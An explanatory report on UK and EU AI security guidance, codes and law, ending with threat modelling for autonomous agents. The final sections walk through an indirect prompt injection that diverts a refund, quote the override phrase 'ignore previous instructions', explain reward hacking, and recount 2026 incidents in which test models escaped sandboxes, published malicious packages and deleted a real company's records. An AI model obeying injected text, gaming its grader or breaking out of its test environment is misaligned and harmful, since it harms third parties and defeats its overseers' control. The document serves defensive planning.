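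The organisation may need to keep some material. The NCSC suggests considering for how long it might need to explain decisions made with the model's help. If a tenant complains that an urgent repair request went to the complaints folder, a log can show what happened, but finding out why could require the exact weights and perhaps the training data. The association would have to balance this against its duty not to keep tenants' letters longer than necessary. For a hosted model, disposal depends on the deletion terms in the contract.

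Under principle 5.2, the team should reconsider its earlier security decisions, record what it would do differently, and share useful lessons from the project through conferences, publications or ATLAS. The NCSC reasons that the technology is developing too quickly for each team to start from scratch. An organisation that adopts models should probably do this at each yearly review, because the people who chose a model may have left by the time the organisation retires it.

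### What changed from the 2022 edition

The NCSC's 2022 edition had sixteen principles. For the 2024 edition it combined three pairs and added two new principles, partly from existing material.

| 2024 principle | 2022 counterpart | Main additions | Main removals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 Awareness | 1.1 | Prompt injection | – |
| 1.2 Threat modelling | 1.2 | An explicit request for a threat model | Combining different models |
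| 1.3 Limiting attackers' knowledge | 1.3 | Attacks on known language models | – |
| 1.4 Vulnerabilities | 2.1 | A chat assistant as the example | Adversarial training |
| 2.1 Supply chain | 2.2 | Malicious model files; bills of materials | Double labelling; random label audits |
| 2.2 Development computers | 2.3 and 2.4 | – | – |
| 2.3 Records | 2.5 | Data Cards, a standard form for describing datasets; an owner for every dataset and model | – |
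| 2.4 Choice of model | 2.6 | Hosted and pre-trained models | What to measure when pruning |
| 3.1 Protecting information | 3.1 and 3.3 | Secure default settings | Risks of using one model in many products |
| 3.2 Monitoring | 3.2 | Prompt injection | – |
| 4.1 Continual learning | 4.1 and 4.2 | – | – |
| 4.2 Inputs | Parts of 2.6, 4.1 and 4.2 | JPEG compression | – |
| 4.3 Incidents and weaknesses | Parts of 3.2 and 5.2 | Consent for researchers to publish | – |
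| 5.1 Disposal | 5.1 | – | – |
| 5.2 Lessons | 5.2 | – | Reporting of weaknesses, now in 4.3 |

According to DataGuidance, the NCSC said the update added coverage of the risks of large language models and put more emphasis on supply chains, life-cycle management and security by design. A comparison of the two editions supports this. The 2022 edition doesn't discuss language models, and its advice on supply chains is mostly about data.

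The best change may be that the NCSC now treats vulnerability reporting as part of running a system. In 2022 it suggested setting up a reporting process in its advice on the end of a system's life, when few users would be left to protect.

Some of the removals are harder to justify. The revision no longer mentions adversarial training, one of the better defences against evasion, or the extra checks on labels. The NCSC also dropped a table that directed different readers to the principles most relevant to them. The table was useful but flawed as a guide to adoption, because it didn't direct senior decision makers to the principles on model failure or choosing a model. The revision also has at least one editing error. It refers readers to principle 2.2 for advice on logging queries, which is in 3.2.

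The May 2024 edition of the principles appears to be the latest. The NCSC has since published other work on AI, including a 2026 paper on adversarial attacks and, in October, a new AI chapter in its research problem book. The UK government's later *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* lists the principles among its references.

### Secrecy and openness

Principles 1.3 and 3.1 encourage organisations to say less about their models, while 4.3 and 5.2 encourage them to share what they learn. The NCSC recognises the conflict and leaves organisations to find a balance. It uses two ATLAS case studies to illustrate the danger of publishing too much: the attack on Proofpoint's email filter and the copying of OpenAI's language model GPT-2. However, developers can learn from those attacks only because someone described them publicly.

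Security engineers have traditionally preferred to assume that an attacker knows how a system works and to keep only a key secret, because a key is easy to change. This approach fits machine learning less well, since a model has no key and knowing its weights helps an attacker. But the value of secrecy depends on the organisation. A supplier with its own private model has a lot to protect, while the association gains only a little by hiding the name of a public model that a fraudster could guess.

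A more practical problem arises when suppliers and buyers both follow the principles. Under 2.1, the association should ask where a model came from and how its maker trained it, but under 1.3, the supplier has a reason not to answer. The sensible compromise is for the supplier to give customers this information in confidence. But a small customer may lack the bargaining power to get it, and a supplier could easily use security as an excuse to hide poor records.

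Timing can also reduce the conflict. The association could report a successful attack to its supplier and the NCSC immediately, then publish the details after replacing the model. Other organisations would learn about the attack later, but the fraudster wouldn't get a guide to a system still in use.

### Simple models and useful ones

Principle 2.4's advice to start with simple models makes sense for sorting emails, but it is harder to apply when a large model can do something that a simple one can't. Following it, the council would first consider option C, the small classifier, but a classifier can't draft replies to residents.

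The NCSC allows for this by saying that the performance requirements should justify a model's complexity. But a team can write the requirements to suit the model it already wants. Only a large model will do if the council's requirement is "draft replies", but a classifier can compete if it is "reduce the time staff spend on each email". With both protections in place, drafting had to save the council about one minute and twenty seconds more per email than sorting alone, which a short trial could test.

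Simple models also have less of a security advantage than people may assume. In 2022 the NCSC suggested that they may face a smaller range of attacks, and nobody can hide instructions for a classifier in an email. But a fraudster beat the linear sorter by changing two phrases. Readable weights help a model's owner understand a failure, but they would help an attacker who obtained them just as much.

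The council could use both models, with the simple classifier sorting every message and passing only routine questions to the large language model. This would expose fewer residents' emails to the riskier model, and the sorting would still work if the language model failed.

### Tools and references that have aged

The parts of the principles that name particular tools have aged the most. Three of the testing tools under principle 1.4 were already in the 2022 edition: Counterfit, CleverHans and the one from the American GARD research programme. The NCSC chose them before its guidance covered language models, so a buyer of a language model shouldn't assume that they test for prompt injection. It would also be sensible to check when each was last updated.

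The NCSC refers to the 2023 edition of NIST's catalogue of attacks, which Vassilev and colleagues replaced in 2025, and NIST has since released another draft. Principle 1.1 describes three groups of attacks, while the NCSC's own 2026 paper lists seven classes and includes attacks on hardware. The 2026 list is a better starting point for training staff. According to Digital Watch, the paper is as cautious about defences as the principles are.

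Principle 2.2 links to older NCSC advice on systems that connect networks with different levels of trust. According to Digital Watch's *NCSC publishes new cross-domain architecture guidance*, newer guidance largely replaces the older advice for new designs. The basic advice to protect stored data and data in transit is still sound.

The recommendation to scan pickle files was already incomplete when the revised edition came out. Nine months earlier, in August 2023, Martin R had warned in an NCSC blog post that scanners might miss the most sophisticated attacks. He suggested safetensors as an alternative and called trusted sources and known hashes or signatures the most important protection. The revised principles don't mention safetensors, so the older blog post is the better guide for buyers on this point.

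### Are the principles too vague?

When the 2022 edition came out, Nigel Cannings, founder of the compliance software company Intelligent Voice, told Tech Monitor that the principles were "vague" and borrowed heavily from conventional software security. He didn't think they were wrong, and he supported their emphasis on educating developers, but he said they didn't explain the risks in enough detail and called them a "direction of travel". Todd R Weiss, an analyst at Futurum Research, was more positive and thought they would encourage people to think critically about security.

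The NCSC wants the principles to help people make informed decisions about their own systems. Both editions state that the principles are not a checklist or a comprehensive assurance framework, meaning a scheme for grading a system. This is reasonable because a mistake by the email sorter and a mistake by a medical system have very different consequences, so no single acceptable error rate would suit both. A checklist could also encourage teams to tick boxes without thinking about how someone might attack their system.

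It doesn't fully answer Cannings, though, because guidance can be specific without being a checklist. In the blog post that launched the principles, which Tech Monitor quotes, the NCSC called them "actionable guidance", and some of them are. For example, the list of records to keep for each model is clear enough for a team to use straight away. But principle 1.2 includes the question of how an owner would notice a jump in the error rate without describing a way to do it, and 2.4 recommends "reputable sources" without explaining how to recognise one.

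The wording of the goals makes this worse. Of the 55 goals in the 2024 edition, 23 begin with "You understand", including all four on the supply chain. A manager can't easily tell whether a team has met a goal like that, and a buyer can't write it into a contract. A goal such as "You can name everyone who labelled the data" would be easier to check and would still suit many kinds of system.

The most specific advice has aged fastest, so adding more detail would make the principles go out of date sooner. The NCSC could reduce that problem by keeping the principles general and updating worked examples separately. The government did something similar for its later code. According to the NCSC's *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice and Technical Standard*, a separate guide to that code gives detailed actions linked to examples of AI in use.

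The lack of detail probably matters most to small organisations. UKAuthority's *NCSC publishes principles for security in machine learning* reported that the NCSC produced the 2022 edition for the public sector and large organisations, which are more likely to have specialists who can fill the gaps. A housing association with one engineer would have to devise its own test for each goal, such as checking 50 messages a day and raising the alarm if it finds four or more mistakes.

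## Which other codes, standards and laws apply, and which are binding?

The NCSC principles are voluntary, like most other published advice on AI security, and nobody can fine an organisation for ignoring them. But if the housing association copies a provision from a voluntary code into a contract, the supplier has to meet it or risk a claim for breach. This works only if the wording is precise enough to check.

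### Advice from security agencies

The NCSC and CISA published joint guidelines in November 2023. Agencies from 18 countries endorsed them, according to the UK government's *A call for views on the cyber security of AI*. The agencies want threat modelling to cover what would happen to users, organisations and wider society if an attacker took over an AI component or it behaved unexpectedly, and they want the resulting decisions recorded.

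The agencies advise checking the security of third-party model suppliers and having an alternative ready for critical systems. They also say developers should treat an imported model as untrusted code, scan it and load it in isolation. The NCSC's own principles, revised six months later, omit the advice on isolation.

The Australian-led guidance on AI supply chains came out in October 2025, backed by agencies from seven other countries, including Britain and the United States. It has only one line on threat modelling, but it has the most practical advice on third-party models. It recommends file formats that can't carry executable code, a register of approved model versions, fresh tests for each new version, and security terms in contracts. For each main risk, it gives a question to ask the vendor, such as how the vendor knows nobody has tampered with a saved model. Most of the risks carry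 identifiers from NIST's catalogue of attacks.

NIST is also adapting its Cybersecurity Framework, which many companies already use, to AI. The framework sorts security work into six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. In December 2025 NIST released a preliminary draft of a profile that applies these functions to three tasks: securing AI systems, using AI for defence and resisting attackers who use AI. The profile covers threats under risk assessment, in "identify", and third-party models under supply-chain risk, in "govern". It is therefore more useful for fitting AI into an existing security programme than for learning how to build a threat model, and NIST can't enforce it.

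### The UK code

The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) is voluntary. It has 13 principles, divided into numbered provisions that use "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. An organisation has to meet the code's requirements only if it wants to say truthfully that it follows the code.

The code gives most of the duties to Developers, who create or adapt a model or system, and System Operators, who deploy one in their own infrastructure. Both shall analyse threats and manage the risks. Their threat modelling should cover poisoning, model inversion and membership inference, and they have to review it whenever someone adds or changes a setting. If a Developer finds a threat it can't remove, it has to tell the System Operators so that they can add it to their own threat models. A buyer could usefully make this disclosure a contractual duty.

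The draft code would have made Developers write a document listing attackers' motives and possible routes of attack. One member of techUK, a trade association for technology companies, called this overly burdensome in techUK's response, *Call for views on the Cyber Security of AI* (2024). The government moved the provision into a separate guide, so a Developer can now follow the code without writing such a document.

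The provisions on third-party models are stricter. Anyone who uses an external component must first assess its AI-specific risks. Developers and System Operators must also rerun evaluations on any released model they intend to use. A System Operator that chooses a poorly documented or poorly secured model must justify the choice in writing, share that justification with its users and add controls. Developers must publish cryptographic hashes and record where they got public training data.

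A manager can check most of these far more easily than the NCSC's "You understand" goals. Rerunning evaluations could be expensive for the association, though the code doesn't specify how many to rerun. The association could reasonably start with a test on 500 of its own old emails.

The code's definitions don't seem to cover tenants. It defines end-users as employees and consumers who use the system, and "affected entities" as people and technologies "not directly affected" by it. A tenant whose urgent repair request is sent to the wrong folder is directly affected but hardly a user. The "not" may be a drafting slip.

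Many respondents to the 2024 consultation wanted more practical detail. The UK government's *Government response on AI cyber security* (2025) reports that 45% of the 107 who answered thought the draft had enough, and 32% thought it didn't. The government wrongly called the 45% a majority, but it still commissioned an implementation guide.

The guide, which the UK government published alongside the code, works through four kinds of project, including a local council's chatbot for planning applications. It explains that "regularly" can mean anything from continuously, for high-risk systems, to once a year, for lower-risk ones. It leaves standards bodies and certification companies to work out how to prove that a system meets the code.

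### From the code to a European standard

The government took the code to the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), which turned it into a technical specification, TS 104 223, in April 2025. ETSI (2025) counted 72 items under the 13 principles. In December it republished the text, almost unchanged, as a full European Standard, EN 304 223, titled *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025).

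National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt the standard and withdraw any conflicting standards. ETSI calls this "national transposition", a phrase also used for turning EU directives into national law. Here the requirement binds only the standards bodies, and companies do not have to follow the standard.

EN 304 223 also has no special status under EU law. A company that follows a standard listed in the EU's Official Journal for a particular law can normally presume that it meets the matching parts of that law. EVS, the Estonian standards body, lists "None" under directives or regulations on its page for EN 304 223, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). Following the standard is worthwhile, but doesn't by itself show that a supplier complies with the EU's AI Act.

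The standard refers to a companion specification, TS 104 216, for assessing whether a system conforms. A buyer can ask a supplier who carried out the assessment, and on which version of the model. The published standard is the safest source to copy contract terms from. In its response, the government says it changed the provision on continuous monitoring from "should" to "shall", but the code and the standard both still use "should".

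### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act is binding, and it can apply to a British company that sells an AI system in the EU. Article 15 covers only systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Providers have to design these to be accurate and robust, and to resist outsiders' attempts to change their use, outputs or performance by exploiting weaknesses. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against:

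- poisoned training data
- poisoned pre-trained components
- inputs designed to cause mistakes
- attacks on confidentiality
- flaws in the model

The second item covers third-party models directly. Article 15 doesn't mention threat modelling, but a provider would almost certainly need to do something very similar to decide which measures are appropriate. Article 9 separately requires a risk management process throughout the system's life, focused on health, safety and fundamental rights. National authorities can fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small companies.

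None of this applies to high-risk systems yet. The duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that came into force on 27 July postponed them, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The new date is 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review. Leaseurope, a leasing industry body, gives 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices and machinery. Other parts of the Act already apply, according to a timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026.

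The detail will come from another standard, prEN 18282, which is still a draft. According to StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence*, its scope lists the same attacks as Article 15, and the standard is meant to provide objective criteria for judging technical solutions. Public comment closed on 15 July 2026, according to DIN, the German standards body (*Artificial intelligence*, 2026).

To save time, the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC (2025) have allowed standards that support the Act to skip the usual final vote if the result of the public enquiry is favourable. Comments from the enquiry are then left until the next edition, so a first edition could contain faults that somebody had already pointed out.

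### The Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software products that can connect to a device or network, whether or not they use AI. A manufacturer must assess the product's security risks and use the assessment in design, development and maintenance. This requirement is the nearest thing in EU law to compulsory threat modelling. The manufacturer must also take care that third-party components, including open-source ones, don't weaken the product, and must list at least the product's main software components.

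Under the timetable the EU adopted in 2024, manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting since 11 September 2026. They must send a first warning within 24 hours of learning of the exploitation. The other main duties start on 11 December 2027, nine days after the AI Act's new start date for stand-alone high-risk systems. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover.

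The Act defines software as computer code, so a program that includes a model counts as a product, but it is unclear whether a file containing only weights counts by itself. The Act also generally excludes services that customers use only through a browser. A company that sold the association an email sorter to install would have duties under the Act if it also sold the sorter in the EU, but it might have none if it offered the sorter only as a website.

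### British law

In Britain, data protection law already applies to any organisation that uses a model to process personal data. It requires security appropriate to the risk and a written contract with any supplier that handles the data for the organisation. Before high-risk processing, the organisation must also write a data protection impact assessment, which partly overlaps with a threat model, though the law doesn't explicitly require a threat model. The association may well need an assessment, since tenants' emails sometimes contain medical details. The regulator can investigate and impose fines.

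The Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018 require operators of essential services, such as energy, water and hospitals, to manage risks to their computer systems. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would extend these rules to data centres and many companies that run other organisations' IT. A housing association would probably remain exempt, but its IT supplier might be covered.

This was still a bill in October 2026. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) said ministers would consider strengthening it, for example on how operators identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses. Parliamentarians, technical experts and operators had yet to work out the details. Nothing in the announcement would require a buyer to examine a third-party model before adopting it.

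In January 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said the government would place binding requirements on the "handful of companies" that build the most powerful AI systems. By October 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, was saying the government would legislate "wherever necessary".

### Who does what with a fine-tuned open model

Suppose a research lab publishes an open model, a software company in Leeds fine-tunes it to rank job applications, and an employer in Dublin installs the product. Ranking job applicants is a high-risk use under the AI Act.

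| | Lab | Software company | Employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role in the UK code | Developer | Developer | System Operator |
| Main security duties in the code | Publish hashes; record where public training data came from; pass on threats it can't remove | Assess the lab's model and rerun evaluations on it; test the product; pass on threats it can't remove | Check the supplier; rerun evaluations; test before use; keep logs |
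| Role in the AI Act | Maker of a component, with separate duties if the model is general-purpose | Provider | Deployer |
| Main duties in the AI Act from December 2027 | Few for this product | Article 15; risk management; technical documents; assessment before sale | Follow the instructions; assign trained people to oversee the system; monitor it; keep logs |

The software company has the heaviest duties under both, even though it may have done only 1% of the training. If the lab's model contained a backdoor, the company couldn't excuse itself by saying the fault was already there, because Article 15 covers pre-trained components. It also couldn't prove beforehand that the model had no backdoor, since no inspection can do that for every model. The words "where appropriate" make the duty possible to meet. The company would have to show that it took sensible measures, such as choosing a known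 publisher, checking the hash, running a backdoor scanner and limiting what the product can do. A dated threat model would be good evidence that it had considered the risk before the sale.

The employer might take on the provider's duties if it fine-tuned the product on its own past hiring decisions. This depends on whether the fine-tuning was a "substantial modification", roughly, a change that the original provider hadn't planned for and that affects compliance. ETSI likewise notes that System Operators can become providers if they alter the system. The employer should ask the software company before fine-tuning the product.

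If the housing association downloaded a public model and fine-tuned it in-house, the association would be both Developer and System Operator under the UK code. It would avoid paying for a finished product but take on the checks that a software company would otherwise have done.

### Should the rules be mandatory?

The government received 123 responses to its 2024 consultation. Of the 116 that answered the main question, 80% supported its plan for a voluntary code followed by a global standard, and 11% opposed it.

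The question didn't ask respondents to choose between voluntary rules and law, so these figures don't show that 80% preferred voluntary rules. Penketh (2024), in *BCS, The Chartered Institute for IT's submission*, answered yes on behalf of the professional body for computing, but recommended mandatory breach reporting and quarterly reports on risk "rather than a voluntary code". A single response could also cover a range of opinions. Some techUK members backed the government's plan, but most of those who contributed saw no need for a new national code.

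Supporters of mandatory rules argue that careless organisations will ignore voluntary ones. Steve Sands, who chairs the BCS security group, predicted that "a substantial part of the market will choose not to do it". Nicola Martin, who chairs its software testing group, thought small companies might skip a voluntary code because they would see it as slowing innovation. Some techUK members doubted that a voluntary code would have "enough teeth" to influence the organisations that most needed it. They cited the Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021 as a law that had improved behaviour.

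There is an economic reason to expect this. Suppose a supplier could cut its annual chance of a breach from 3% to 1% by spending £20,000 a year on better checks. If a breach would cost the supplier £300,000, and its customers and their tenants £3 million, the checks would save the supplier an average of £6,000 a year and everyone else £60,000. The checks would be well worth doing overall, but the supplier would lose £14,000 a year by doing them. A large customer could correct this through its contract, but the association probably couldn't, and its tenants have no contract with the supplier.

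The UK government argued that it needed to understand the evidence better before regulating, and that countries should first agree on basic requirements. Otherwise, companies that sell in several countries would face conflicting rules. Several techUK members added that the code repeats much of what existing standards cover, such as ISO/IEC 27001 on managing information security. Matching 72 new provisions to existing controls takes up scarce specialists' time, and the burden would be greatest for small companies.

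Adam Leon Smith, an AI standards expert who spoke for BCS, said the industry has an agreed baseline for securing a Windows server but not a machine-learning model. BCS wanted a mandatory code, but his point helps the case for waiting, because an inspector can't easily enforce "secure enough" if experts haven't settled what that means. The EU's experience supports him to some extent, since it passed the law first and then postponed the high-risk rules partly because the standards were late.

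Neither side produced much evidence on cost. Of the 65 organisations that answered, 62% expected the code to have financial implications, but very few gave figures. The UK government said it believed a successful attack would cost more than good security. That comparison leaves out the likelihood of an attack and how much the code would reduce it.

Waiting for binding rules also has drawbacks. techUK estimated that Britain took about eight years to move from voluntary to binding rules for internet-connected consumer devices. Six years may be a fairer figure, since the voluntary code dates from 2018 and the law took effect in April 2024. That is still a long wait for tenants whose letters are already going through a model.

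The case for making duties legally binding is much stronger for some than for others. Publishing a hash, naming the base model and telling customers about a breach take little effort, and anyone can check whether a supplier has done them. The code also requires Developers and System Operators to ensure that systems are designed to "withstand adversarial AI attacks". No regulator could test that reliably, because researchers have repeatedly broken published defences. A law could sensibly start with disclosure and leave robustness to standards until the tests improve.

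The government considered a form on which AI companies would tell customers how they had secured a product. It dropped the idea because of the burden on companies and possible legal liability, and because it expected a code to improve security more. The form might have been more useful than the code to a small buyer, because it would have provided much of the information that the association now has to request from each supplier.

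### The instruments compared

| Instrument | Threat modelling | Third-party models | Can anyone enforce it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint guidelines, November 2023 | Assess the effects of a compromised component and record decisions | Check the supplier; scan and isolate imported models | No |
| UK code, January 2025 | Analyse threats; review after changes to settings | Assess risks; rerun evaluations; justify poorly documented models | Only through a contract |
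| ETSI EN 304 223, December 2025 | As in the UK code | As in the UK code | Only through a contract |
| Australian-led guidance, October 2025 | Recommended in one line | Safe file formats, approved versions, questions for vendors | No |
| NIST profile for AI, draft of December 2025 | Part of risk assessment | Part of supply-chain risk | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Implied by the duty to choose appropriate measures | Measures against poisoned pre-trained components | Yes, for high-risk systems, from December 2027 or August 2028 |
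| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Compulsory risk assessment | Due care over all components | Yes; reporting since September 2026, most duties from December 2027 |
| UK data protection law | Impact assessment for high-risk processing | Written contract with suppliers that handle personal data | Yes, now |
| UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | AI additions under discussion | AI additions under discussion | Not while it remains a bill |

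## Does the method still work for models that act on their own?

Suppose the district council adopts a language model to draft replies and later lets it issue refunds, close cases and send emails without waiting for an officer. The model is now part of an agent, a system that takes actions as well as giving answers. The council can still use the four questions of threat modelling, and its old diagram is a good place to start. But a successful attack could now send a refund to the wrong account, whereas before it would have produced a bad draft that an officer might have caught.

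An agent works in a loop. A program builds a prompt from the council's instructions, the resident's email and a list of tools, such as "search records" or "issue refund". If the model replies with a tool request in the agreed format, the program carries it out, adds the result to the prompt and runs the model again. This continues until the model writes that the task is finished. The model produces only text, but the program holds the passwords and uses them based on what the model wrote.

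### Prompt injection, step by step

A fraudster can exploit this loop without breaking into anything:

1. The fraudster emails the council about a refund and adds a paragraph in white text on a white background. It gives a "corrected" account number and an instruction to pay at once.
2. The program pastes the whole email into the prompt, below the council's own instructions.
3. The model continues from the combined text and writes a refund request containing the fraudster's account number.
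4. The program checks that the request is in the right format and that the agent may issue refunds. Both are true, so it pays.
5. The program adds "refund issued" to the prompt, and the agent sends a polite reply and closes the case.

This is indirect prompt injection, because the fraudster never uses the agent directly. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) describes it as instructions embedded in content that an agent retrieves, such as a document, tool result, ticket or page. The council therefore has to consider every text its agent might read, including attachments and old case notes. Criminals are already developing tools for these attacks, according to *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026).

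### Why the cure for SQL injection doesn't work here

Many engineers will recognise this as a relative of SQL injection, an attack on databases that is nearly 30 years old. SQL is a language for querying databases. A careless program might build a query by pasting in whatever a visitor types, so that "Patel" gives:

`SELECT balance FROM accounts WHERE name = 'Patel'`

If the visitor types `x' OR '1'='1` instead, the query ends with `WHERE name = 'x' OR '1'='1'`. The last part is true for every row, so the database returns everyone's balance.

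Programmers can prevent this with a parameterised query, which sends the command and the visitor's text to the database separately. The database then treats the text as a name to look up, whatever it contains.

David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025) that language models don't separate commands from data as a database does. They only predict the next token from all the text so far. Developers can mark part of a prompt as data, train the model to prioritise the operator's instructions, or try to detect attacks. But the underlying technology still doesn't distinguish instructions from data, so David C thinks it very possible that nobody will ever fully prevent prompt injection.

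He suggests thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its permissions on behalf of someone who lacks them. Programmers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy, but with a language model they can only make the trick less likely and limit the damage. A system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for a language model.

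The argument shows that there is no guarantee attacks will fail, but not how often they succeed. A future model might follow injected instructions so rarely that the council could accept the risk.

### How often do attacks succeed?

The measured rate depends heavily on how hard the tester tries. GLM-5.2, for example, resisted every published hijacking attack in CAISI's test, but not all of the new ones. A supplier could truthfully advertise the first result. Salbego's study of 14 models used an adaptive method, which is closer to what a determined attacker would do. A buyer should therefore treat a low rate on a fixed list of public attacks as the best case.

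Even a low success rate for attacks gives limited protection against someone who can keep trying. If 1% of malicious emails worked and each attempt were independent, a fraudster who sent 200 would have an 87% chance of succeeding at least once.

Filters for known phrases do little to change this. David C warns against relying on them because an attacker can reword "ignore previous instructions" in endless ways. He also advises buyers to beware of any product whose maker claims it can "stop" prompt injection.

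### Limiting what the agent can reach

Since the model may follow a stranger's instructions, the council should plan for what happens when it does. According to David C, the worst case is whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. The council can work out this worst case before it chooses a model.

| Tool | What a stranger could do with it | Limit set outside the model |
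|---|---|---|
| Search records | Copy other residents' details | The program supplies only the sender's record |
| Send email | Send out records, or commit fraud in the council's name | Replies go only to the address on the case |
| Open web pages | Hide personal details in a web address and so send them to the site's owner | The program allows only listed sites |
| Issue refunds | Divert money | Refunds go only to the account that paid, up to £500 a day in total |

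The £500 limit caps the direct loss from refunds even if the model follows every malicious email it receives, and the council could not get the same assurance from any improvement to the model.

David C recommends a rule that came out of a discussion between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. While a model processes text from someone, it should have no more privileges than that person. A stranger can't search the council's records, so an agent reading a stranger's email shouldn't be able to either. If the agent reads 100 residents' emails to summarise the week's complaints, it should have only the privileges that all 100 share, which probably means it can't read private records or send anything.

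The rule is easy to apply to a narrow task, but it limits a general assistant, whose main attraction is that it can read anything and act on it. An officer could approve the riskier actions, but 200 approvals a day at 20 seconds each would take over an hour, and the officer might soon approve them without reading. The council would do better to remove a tool that the agent rarely needs.

The program should also log any request it refuses. Attackers usually have to refine an attack, so a refused request for another resident's record may be an early sign of one.

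### What the principles leave out about training

The NCSC says its principles do not specifically cover reinforcement learning, because developers build such systems in a fundamentally different way. It thinks the principles may still provide a foundation, but that developers will probably need to consider other risks. This gap was modest when most buyers wanted classifiers, but it has grown much larger now that reinforcement learning is a standard part of training agents.

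In reinforcement learning, the model attempts practice tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The tasks and graders largely determine what the model learns, as labelled examples do for the email sorter. The principles recommend that developers record datasets and vet labellers, but they don't cover who wrote the practice tasks or who could alter a grader.

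A grader can also reward the wrong behaviour without anyone tampering with it. Suppose a supplier trains an agent to handle enquiries and scores 1 for each case it closes. An agent that tries to answer properly closes 80% of its cases and averages 0.8. One that closes every case immediately averages 1, so training favours it. Researchers call this reward hacking. The agent would be useless to residents even if the practice tasks, the grader and the training records were all exactly as the supplier intended.

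A buyer can ask who made the tasks and graders, and how the supplier checks for reward hacking. The council could also run its own test by giving the agent a request it can't complete with its permissions. The agent should stop and tell an officer, and if it starts looking for another way into the records, it would be a poor choice even if it writes well.

### The 2026 incidents

The AI companies' own security tests provided evidence that agents do sometimes look for another way in. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and got into Hugging Face's live systems. This prompted Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to search its past tests, and it published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on 30 July. CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and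 The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026) reported similar cases at Meta and Google.

The fullest account is Anthropic's September assessment, published after it found a fourth incident. All four occurred in exercises in which a model had to break into a fictional target and retrieve secret information. The instructions said there was no internet access, but the outside company that built the exercises had left a connection open by mistake. The models ran without the safeguards Anthropic adds to its released products.

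Claude Mythos 5 went furthest. It needed a phone number to register an email address, so it tried to use payment credentials and find cryptocurrency to buy one. When that failed, it found a free email provider and opened an account on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, where it published three versions of a malicious package. Fifteen systems installed it. The model then used credentials leaked by one of those systems to get into a security company's database.

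Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target, and deleted some of the company's records. In its written reasoning, the model recognised that the company was real but assumed that it was part of the exercise. An internal research model spent a long time checking whether the internet it had reached was real, and wrongly concluded that this was a complete replica. It stopped when it realised its mistake. In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into other organisations' systems after it was unable to abort its task.

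In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models' reasoning kept referring to a simulation. By September it had decided that it had relied too much on what the models wrote. Its researchers had rerun Mythos 5 from points partway through the incident, with stronger signs that the systems were real. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm but carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the incidents to recklessness and to "biased reasoning", in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue.

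Anthropic didn't trace the incidents to any single cause in training. Some of the biased reasoning appeared during reinforcement learning, but it didn't become more common as training went on, which suggests the practice tasks weren't directly rewarding it. Adding tasks designed to encourage good behaviour reduced the biased reasoning. These findings give buyers a reason to ask about the practice tasks, though they don't show that reinforcement learning caused the incidents.

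The council shouldn't infer that its agent is likely to hack anyone. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to carry out a cyber attack. A second search, covering about 481 million transcripts, found no other case as serious. Anthropic is assessing its own products here, though it has given METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, wide access for an independent investigation.

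Milder examples have come from tests unrelated to hacking. In a business simulation, Claude Fable 5 found justifications for price fixing, which it had earlier called unethical. An agent told to clear a council's backlog could similarly justify using a password left in a case note.

### Does a threat need an attacker?

Threat models have always been able to include failures with no attacker, such as power cuts, and principle 1.2 asks developers to plan for failures that happen "either unintentionally or because of an adversary". An agent differs from a power cut because it can try many ways around a security control. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), voluntary advice from the American agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, tells organisations to expect that agents will frequently find and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities. An engineer who treated the agent as ordinary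 unreliable software might leave an unused connection open, on the assumption that no accident would ever involve it.

The council could therefore list the agent itself as a possible source of harm, much like an employee with the same access. It would only need to ask what the agent could do with its tools and what would stop it, not whether the agent has motives. Volume matters more here than malice, because even a one-in-a-million chance of an unprompted leak would add up to about 4% a year. That is more than twice the chance of all the attacks combined under the council's safest drafting design.

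There is also a good case for keeping the two subjects apart. NIST, NSA and CISA use the term "control incident" for significant actions that an agent takes without being instructed to and that break the operator's rules. They exclude actions caused by prompt injection or a deliberate backdoor, because an attacker gave the instruction. An AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas a system or its information is the target of a cyber security incident. One can lead to the other, but an agent could make an unauthorised payment or move a machine without any breach of computer security.

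The usual tools for analysing attackers also work badly on a model. For example, nobody can reliably fill in an attacker profile for an agent. Fixing the cause requires retraining, which a security team can't do and a buyer can't order. If security staff also had to assess models' reasoning, they might have less time for the criminals already emailing the council.

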